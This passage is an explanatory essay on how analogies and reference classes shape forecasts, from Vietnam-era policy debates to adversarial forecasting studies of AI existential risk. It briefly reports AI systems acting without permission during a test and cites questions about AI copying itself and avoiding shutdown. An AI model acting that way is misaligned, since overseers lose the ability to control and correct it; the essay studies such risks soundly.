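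The French precedent could also mislead. That same winter, Johnson worried that the besieged American base at Khe Sanh would become another Dien Bien Phu. But the United States had far more air power than France had had, and the base held. Ball's comparison was useful for anticipating the political difficulty of the war, but much less so for predicting how a particular battle would go.

### What analogies do for the people who use them

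The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made the fullest study of these arguments in *Analogies at War* (1992). He argues that an analogy helps a decision-maker with six tasks: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, finding a course of action, and evaluating the options by their chances of success, their morality, and their dangers. The table compares the answers drawn from Korea with those that critics of escalation could draw from the French war.

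| Task | Korea | France in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | The North is attacking the South | Foreigners are fighting a nationalist revolution |
| Assess the stakes | The security of Asia and trust in American promises | A painful but limited loss |
| Suggest a policy | Intervene | Negotiate and leave |
| Predict success | Likely with enough effort | Unlikely with any number of troops |
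| Judge its morality | Resisting aggression is right | A foreign army will look like a colonial one |
| Warn of dangers | China may enter if America goes too far | A long war that the public turns against |

Someone who accepts the Korean answer to the first task will tend to accept the next four too. This helps explain why Ball found it hard to change minds by pointing out particular differences between Korea and Vietnam. He was asking colleagues to give up a whole account of the war, including their reasons for thinking it just and winnable.

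Many historians and political scientists have doubted that analogies have much influence. They argue that leaders first choose a policy for strategic or domestic political reasons, then look for a respectable precedent, which can be found for almost any policy. Bundy's memorandum seems to fit this pattern, because he had favoured escalation for months before he explained why the awkward precedent did not apply.

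Khong's first answer is that officials also used analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. From declassified documents and interviews with surviving members of the administration, he found that officials relied on the Korean War analogy in confidential discussions as well as in speeches. This is evidence that analogies were not only propaganda. But officials also try to persuade one another, so a sceptic can say that Lodge mentioned Munich in the White House for the same reason that Johnson mentioned it to reporters.

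Khong's second answer is stronger. The wish to contain Communism explains why Johnson intervened, but it would equally have supported the heavier bombing and wider mobilisation that the military chiefs wanted. Johnson instead increased the bombing of the North gradually, and in July he sent troops without calling up the reserves. Khong argues that the Korean precedent accounts for both the decision to fight and the restraint, because it gave reason to think that intervention would work but that China would enter the war if the United States pressed the North too hard. This close fit suggests that the analogy was not an excuse invented afterwards, which would only have needed to justify the decision in general.

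The match is good evidence, but domestic politics could also explain some of the details. Johnson was trying to get a large programme of social legislation through Congress that summer, and calling up the reserves would have started a public debate about the cost of the war. He might therefore have made the same choice about the reserves even if he had no interest in Korea. Domestic politics explains the limits on bombing near China less well, so Khong's case is more convincing there.

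Khong uses cognitive psychology to explain why people keep using poor analogies. People cope with too much information by fitting it into schemas, which are simplified mental pictures of familiar kinds of event. They tend to choose the schema that comes to mind most easily, or one that superficially resembles the new event. They then use it to fill in what they do not know, tend to notice evidence that agrees with it, and give it up only when the evidence against it is very strong.

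An experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, published in 1981, shows that irrelevant details can bring a schema to mind. He gave students an account of an imaginary crisis in which a small country faced attack by a larger neighbour. One version included details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and another included details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees escaping in small boats. The details had no bearing on whether to intervene, but students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend it, although they did not judge the crisis to be more like that war than the other students did.

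The careers of Dean Rusk and George Ball also suggest that each man was influenced by the war he knew best. Rusk, who was secretary of state in both 1962 and 1965, had been the senior official for East Asia when North Korea attacked in 1950. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government and had followed its war in Indochina closely. Khong's psychological account therefore explains the use of the better analogy about as easily as the use of the worse one, and it isn't enough by itself to determine which analogy is better.

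### Sorting the known from the presumed

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history more carefully. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advises officials to first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they merely presume. When somebody proposes an analogy, they should then list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. The purpose is to find which beliefs about the present need checking before anyone acts on them.

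Neustadt and May discuss the decisions of 1965, and their method is easy to try on the evidence in Bundy's memorandum. At the end of June, the lists might have looked like this:

- **Known:** About 70,000 Americans were in South Vietnam. The bombing of the North was in its fifth month and had not stopped the war. Saigon had changed governments repeatedly.
- **Unclear:** Nobody could say whether the Viet Cong would keep up their recent pace, how many northern troops would join them, or how long Americans would accept rising casualties.
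- **Presumed:** Enough American troops would make Hanoi stop or negotiate. The southern government would grow stronger behind them. China would stay out if the United States was careful.

The decision depended mostly on the third list. To test it against the French war, an official would need the similarities, which Bundy called superficial and did not list together. The enemy was again a Communist movement, with many of the same leaders and years of experience fighting a Western army in the same country. It was strong in the countryside, the local government had trouble rallying nationalists, and the foreign army depended on voters at home who could lose patience. Most of these facts are in Bundy's text.

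He also should have examined the differences more carefully. America did lack France's colonial ambitions, but that concerned why Americans were fighting and gave officials little basis for predicting whether Hanoi would give in. Another difference supported the opposite conclusion from the one he intended. He cited the French parliament's refusal to let conscripts serve in Indochina as one sign of how half-hearted France had been. The United States could send conscripts, which gave it more soldiers but also meant that the war directly affected many more families.

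Judged by both lists, the French war gives good reason to doubt the first two presumptions but provides almost no evidence about China. For that, an official would have to look to the Korean War, in which China had intervened. A single decision can require different precedents for different questions, so nobody has to choose one of them as the one correct analogy for the war.

Neustadt and May add a test called Alexander's question. In 1976, when the American government was considering vaccinating the whole population against swine flu, the public-health expert Russell Alexander asked his colleagues what new evidence would change their minds. In July 1965 somebody could have asked what Hanoi would have to do, and by when, to show that more troops were not working. By the end of the year there were about 184,000 American troops in Vietnam and no negotiations. McNamara advised sending many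 more and admitted that they would not guarantee success. Because nobody had agreed on an answer beforehand, he could treat the disappointing result as a reason to increase the effort.

The method has no rule for how much weight to give any likeness, so Ball and Bundy could have filled in identical lists and still disagreed. Choosing the items that matter is also much easier after the war is over. Neustadt and May promised only a modest improvement in how officials reason. Even that might have been useful in June 1965, when the president received a page of conclusions about an unwelcome precedent, and the page included only one of the two lists.

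Matthijs Maas extended the study of analogies in policymaking to AI in *AI is Like…* (2023). He collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each might imply for policy. He also reviews cases in which the choice of analogy affected how courts and legislators regulated the internet. Maas warns against adopting analogies without reflection, but he does not argue that lawmakers should stop using them.

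## Procedures tried for settling which comparison counts

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to use bets to get past their disagreement over precedents. The *AI 2027* team and their critics wrote a joint statement. Neustadt and May taught officials to list how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs. Other proposals address the choice of reference class more directly, and range from a formula for comparing two classes to eight weeks of organised argument between forecasters.

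### Turning classes into hypotheses

Eight years before his argument with Yudkowsky about takeoff, Christiano (2013) offered "the rules and etiquette of reference class tennis", to quote the full title of his post *Induction*. He focused on disasters so serious that even a 1 percent chance should affect policy. Dismissing such a disaster on historical grounds requires being more than 99 percent sure that the historical pattern will continue, and history seldom supports that much confidence when conditions have changed.

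One of Christiano's examples was a future war. Someone who compares it with all past wars will expect humanity to survive, as it has every time so far. Someone who compares it only with wars between nuclear powers has hardly any cases and must reason about the weapons instead. Christiano was satisfied with neither approach. A war today is clearly more dangerous than a war in 1500, but the old wars are still evidence about a new one.

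His advice was to stop asking which class the war belongs to and to write down the general rule that each class suggests. The disputants then compare the rules on two points, how simple each is and how probable it makes everything that has happened so far. For simplicity, Christiano suggested giving a rule of length *K* a prior probability proportional to e^(−*K*), which is roughly the chance that a monkey hitting keys at random would type it. Each extra unit of length makes a rule about 2.7 times less likely at the start. For two rules A and B,

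Pr(A | record) / Pr(B | record) = e^(*K*_B − *K*_A) × Pr(record | A) / Pr(record | B).

Suppose people worry that a new technology X might cause a catastrophe Z, which has never happened. A sceptic proposes the rule "Z never happens", which is short and fits the record perfectly. The rule "Z has a 1 percent chance of happening each year" fits much worse, because it gives 300 years without Z a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent. This worse fit counts against the second rule about as heavily as three extra units of length would, since e^(−3) is also about 5 percent.

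The worried person, however, has a third rule, "Z cannot happen until X exists". It fits the record as well as the sceptic's rule, since a past without Z has a probability of 1 under both. The second factor in the formula then drops out, leaving only the difference in the rules' lengths. The table assumes, for illustration, that these two rules are the only remaining candidates and that, if the longer one is true, Z has an even chance of happening in the century after X arrives.

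| Extra length of "until X exists" | Probability of the longer rule | Chance of Z in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 27% | 13% |
| 3 units | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 units | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Two people who agree about every event in history can therefore still give probabilities of 13 percent and 0.3 percent, because one considers "until X exists" a simple addition and the other considers it contrived.

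Christiano expected people to disagree about how long a rule is, because its length depends on the language it is written in and people have different concepts. He suspected that this was partly why environmentalists and climate sceptics disagree. In such cases, he advised finding the concept that one side thinks is simple and the other thinks is complicated, and arguing about that. The test is whether the concept explains enough to be worth defining in a language that starts with only logic. "Wanting" something, for example, is very hard to define in purely logical terms, but it explains so much of what people and animals do that defining it is worthwhile.

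"Made possible by a technology" passes this test easily. If the idea takes 20 units to define and saves 2 units each time it explains why some kind of accident never happened before a certain date, the savings equal the length of the definition after ten kinds of accident. Plane crashes, reactor meltdowns and computer viruses are three, and it would not be hard to find seven more. So the sceptic can't reasonably object that "until X exists" is an odd condition. He can still deny that AI would make human extinction possible in the way aeroplanes made plane crashes possible, and the record before AI provides no evidence on that question. Christiano said that someone who defeats the argument from history still has to answer all the particular arguments.

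Christiano's method explains why Hanson and Yudkowsky got stuck in 2008 over whether "sudden acceleration in growth" was a natural concept. On this account, each man was using a language in which his own rule could be stated briefly.

The length of a translation manual between two languages limits how much a rule's prior can differ between them. If the manual is 2 units long, the priors can differ by at most a factor of e², or about 7, but a manual of 10 units allows a factor of about 22,000. Christiano argued that the manual is short for simple formal languages, and that people mostly accept the same logic. Ordinary human language has far more concepts, and nobody can write out the manual. He admitted that an argument would be doomed if it began by establishing that "human" is a natural category.

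The procedure is still useful as a convention for debate. It requires disputants to state a rule instead of naming a class, check the rule against the whole record, and say which concept they disagree about. Christiano offered it as a way of judging arguments, not as a way of thinking. He trusted people to come up with good hypotheses but not to judge them. However, nobody seems to have measured the length of a hypothesis about AI, and Christiano himself relied on graphs and offers to bet when he argued with Yudkowsky in 2021.

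### Using several classes at once

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, suggested in the same year that people could use several reference classes instead of choosing one, weight each by how relevant it seems, and combine the results. He argued that people already do this when they look for somewhere to eat in an unfamiliar city. They consider the online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own record of liking Asian food, and give most weight to whichever has best predicted their enjoyment. They can then adjust the answer for something they know about the particular case. In Muehlhauser's example, someone who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour should ignore the reviews.

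He also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because the definite article implies there is only one and tends to end the conversation. This small change would have helped with taw's class of failed prophecies, which taw had presented as the default.

The method needs a track record on which to base the weights. In the restaurant example, the diner has eaten hundreds of meals and can check which source of advice was right. There is no such record for AI, and an invented example shows how much then depends on the weights.

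| Reference class | Chance of catastrophe | Sceptic's weight | Worried person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies of doom | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| New technologies that people feared | 0.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Arrivals of a more capable species | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.7%** | **35.2%** |

Both people use the same three classes and base rates, but their answers still differ by a factor of six. Nearly all of each answer comes from the last class. If the sceptic cut its weight from 10 percent to 1 percent and moved the difference to failed prophecies, his answer would fall to about 1.3 percent. So in arguing about that weight, they are back to arguing about how much AI resembles a new species.

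Weighting the three classes equally gives 17 percent, but this isn't neutral, because the answer depends on how people divide up history. If the sceptic splits feared technologies into railways, electricity, nuclear power, modified crops and computers, each with the same 0.5 percent, there are seven classes and the average drops to 7.6 percent. If the worried person instead splits the arrivals of new species into three separate cases, the average rises to 30 percent. Both splits change the answer without adding any evidence. The averaging method also matters. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, because this stops one high estimate from dominating. With the original three classes, that method gives 3.6 percent instead of 17.

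A reader of Muehlhauser's proposal wanted to forecast the arrival of AI by basing three quarters of his estimate on Hanson's growth eras and the rest on trends in particular technologies, but he said he did not know how to put the second part together. Another reader asked whether someone who selects and weights outside views isn't just taking the inside view. A third replied that this was true only if the forecaster chose the classes freely, and that he could instead fix his list of classes before framing the question. taw had recommended much the same in 2009. This is sound advice for forecasting next year's building projects, but it comes too late for AI risk because everyone in the debate already knows which answer each class gives.

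One result from statistics bears on disputes where each side insists that its class is the right one. Bayesian model averaging, the textbook way to combine models, shifts weight towards those that predict the data best. Monteith and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that it assumes exactly one of the models is true. Suppose that one model puts the chance of an event at 20 percent, another puts it at 60 percent, and the true chance is 40 percent. If the event happens in 80 of 200 observations, the textbook method favours the 60 percent model by about 110 to 1 and forecasts close to 60 percent. An even mixture of the two models would have been exactly right. They proposed treating mixtures as candidates too, and in their tests this predicted better. The same approach could help if AI is partly like electricity and partly like a new species, but finding the right mixture in this example took 200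 observations.

### A test from the history of computer chips

Muehlhauser also gave a case where he thought detailed knowledge had worked better than extrapolation. The speed of a single computer processor had risen steadily for decades, but the trend broke down in about 2004 for reasons that engineers understood. A reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, and Muehlhauser had a researcher go through the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps.

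The engineers had anticipated the causes fairly well. The main problem was that current leaks through transistors as they get smaller, and a 1974 paper had already described one form of this. The 2001 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" of problems with no known solution, which the industry might reach as early as 2003. But the researcher found many people who said progress *might* stop and no one who said it *would*. The roadmaps published up to 2005 kept projecting speeds that turned out to be far too high. The 2007 edition was the first to cut the expected growth, from about 17 percent a year to about 8.

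The researcher could not decide whether to call this a success. The roadmaps described their figures as targets, which companies might set high on purpose, and Muehlhauser paused the project before anyone in the industry had explained them. Robert Dennard, the lead author of the 1974 paper, wrote back that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and engineers had indeed worked around earlier obstacles. Still, someone who took both the trend and the warnings seriously would probably have been less surprised than someone who relied on the trend alone, which is a modest argument for combining views. The project covers only one trend, but it is about as close as these discussions have come to the systematic comparison that Hanson asked for in 2009.

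### Giving up the phrase "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* group, proposed a more drastic change in vocabulary. In 2019 he had summarised the research on superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and urged everyone to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he concluded that the concept was now doing more harm than good and asked people to stop using the term.

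He had noticed that people used "outside view" for nearly anything, including counting past cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and finding an idea too weird to believe. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. People used "inside view" just as loosely, and his lists of uses for the two terms both included Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive.

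His main complaint was that people trust the other methods because of evidence for a different one. Psychologists showed that people forecast better when they consult the record of similar cases, but they did not show the same for dismissing whatever sounds like science fiction, or for sensing a bias towards early dates and pushing the estimate back by an amount that feels right. When someone says "on the outside view, this is unlikely", the listener can't tell whether the speaker has a set of data in mind or only a feeling.

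Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, not to give it up. By his list, Cegłowski's householder, who turns away the visitors in robes, is using an anti-weirdness heuristic, Hanson's growth eras are trend extrapolation, and Russell's gorillas are an analogy. Kokotajlo described analogy as like a reference class but with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the resemblance weak.

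Yudkowsky agreed about the abuse but doubted that the proposed remedy would work. He predicted in a comment that people would keep picking whatever cases gave the answer they wanted and would merely rename it "reference class forecasting". He proposed that if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than those cases differ from one another, the argument is an analogy and nobody should call it an outside view. This rule is the second condition of his 2012 definition of reference class tennis, and it is just as weak when the cases in the class vary widely.

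He added a distinction that is more useful in practice. The outside view's successes, he said, came from predicting another case from the same population as the past ones, as when somebody predicts this year's Christmas shopping from last year's. Superforecasters who extrapolate take a trend line that has been straight for twenty years, extend it by five, and allow for the chance that it will bend. Both methods differ from choosing five historical events that all ended the same way and asserting that a sixth belongs with them.

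Someone objected that this was a difference of degree, because even the Christmas shopper has to decide whether to count the last ten years or all the years since growing up, and has to judge that this year is like the others. That is correct, but the degree matters a great deal. The shopper's choices mostly give similar answers, which a person can check in a minute by trying several. Trying several reference classes for AI gives probabilities from almost zero to almost one.

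The distinction favours some of the evidence on each side of the AI debate. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index are series of measurements, and extending them a year or two is close to what superforecasters do. Failed prophecies, extinct species and growth eras are collections of chosen events. But the measurements concern what AI systems can do, and people turn to the chosen events when they want to know whether those systems will be dangerous.

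Kokotajlo's post was popular, but one later review was hostile. The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful, and thought that misuse was a poor reason to abandon a term, since people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too. The reviewer added that the purpose of giving up a word is to remember what one meant by it, after which one can use it again. The reviewer recalled that people who invoked the ban on the term had generally made conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that others had told him the ban helped, and that a poll would ideally settle the matter. Another commenter had never seen anyone invoke it. All of them relied on anecdotes, and there seems to have been no poll.

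A second reviewer took a middle position, saying that it helps to know whether an argument is based on patterns, like those on the "outside" list, or on mechanisms, like those on the "inside" list.

 

Naming the method does not settle which comparison to use. In one of Kokotajlo's own model sentences, a speaker is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, but leans towards the species. The speaker honestly calls this an analogy, but that label gives a listener who leans the other way no reason to switch.

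### Eight weeks of argument

These proposals all came from people reasoning about how others should argue. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from the main threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

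The Institute then tried again with fewer people and more effort, this time on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on this project, which recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

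Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

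| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Some severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by a fifth, but the discussions may have caused little of that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The sceptics, who put in far more hours, barely changed their estimates.

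Lack of effort doesn't explain this failure well, because the participants had worked hard. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments accurately, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reference class tennis would stop if people listened to each other.

### The search for cruxes

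The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. An invented example shows how, before anyone knows the answer, a question can be expected to do that. A concerned person puts the risk at 24 percent, a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, and the question is whether testers will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system.

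| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 50% | 25% | 23% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Gap between them | | 21.3 points | 22.3 points |

The gap is now 23 points, and it shrinks whatever the testers find. A "yes" surprises the sceptic, who moves up by more than the concerned person does, while a "no" moves the concerned person down by more than it moves the sceptic. If the chance of a "yes" is 30 percent, the average of their two probabilities, the expected gap is 22 points, so the question closes about 4 percent of the current gap on average.

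The best real question did about as well. It asked whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. The other 95 percent would remain in 2030. (The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 bears on this question, but acting without permission during a test is not the same as being able to replicate and resist shutdown.)

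Part of the trouble was that the groups wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Progress on one group's questions would often not change the other's views. The economic effects of AI in the next few years and many of the usual capability milestones take up much of the public argument, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

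Whether their peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups. The researchers think this is most likely because people expect their peers to change their minds only when something important has been learned. People may also be following their peers' opinions, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A low score for any single question was perhaps inevitable. For one question due by 2030 to remove most of the disagreement, the participants would have had to agree on nearly everything else, and then their estimates would probably not have started at 0.1 and 25 percent. Several questions together might remove more of it, but nobody can simply add up their effects because the study did not measure how the answers were related.

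### The old comparisons again

The researchers found that the two groups' forecasts rested on different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity look unlikely. The concerned participants started from the arrival of more intelligent species, and from what humans did to the large mammals of most continents. They were also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. After eight weeks of work, the participants were still divided by much the same precedents that Tegmark and LeCun used on stage in Toronto that June.

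The precedents and the forecasts were correlated in the study, but the precedents may not have caused the forecasts, since someone who fears AI for other reasons will also find the precedent of the extinct mammals convincing.

The exercise did narrow down the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were only ten percentage points apart. Severe harm included the loss of half the population or a fall in human well-being to a very low level. The groups differed mainly over timing. The sceptics gave severe harm a 30 percent chance, which, spread evenly over the thousand years, would put a little over 2 percent before 2100. Their figure for existential catastrophe by then was 0.12 percent, partly because that is a narrower category, and presumably also because they expected the early decades to be safer than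 the later ones. Rosenberg and colleagues list four more specific sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

These are questions about causes, and a disputant can work on them without first deciding what AI resembles. The answers about timing need some care, though, because participants with different ideas of what counts as AI displacing humans could give dates centuries apart while expecting the same events. A commenter on the study asked, for example, whether it would count if people chose to follow AI advisers who faithfully served their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into something artificial.

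Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high. One said his side regarded a 1 percent risk as high, and another thought the policy response should be the same at 1 percent as at 25. For people who hold these views, the dispute over reference classes may matter less to government policy than the gap between the estimates suggests.

### Results since 2025

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* at the end of 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". In most of science, rivals in an adversarial collaboration design and run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none,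 and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. One said that the joint studies had shown when his own intuition held and when his collaborator's did. The forecasters had no experiment that could show them this, so it is less surprising that they ended with the views they started with.

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI test results that occurred. In 2026 the Institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

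This is evidence against the assumption that the world changes slowly, at least for AI abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The 2023 participants had said that progress in many abilities would barely change their estimates of the risk, and the researchers left open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

By 2026 the two kinds of forecaster gave similar dates for powerful AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be better than nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job. Among those considering a world where this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The people and the question were different from those in 2023, when the two groups' dates for AI displacing humanity were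 405 years apart. Even so, a sceptic who expects such systems by 2047 can no longer rely much on their being far away, and has to explain why the centuries after their arrival should be safe.
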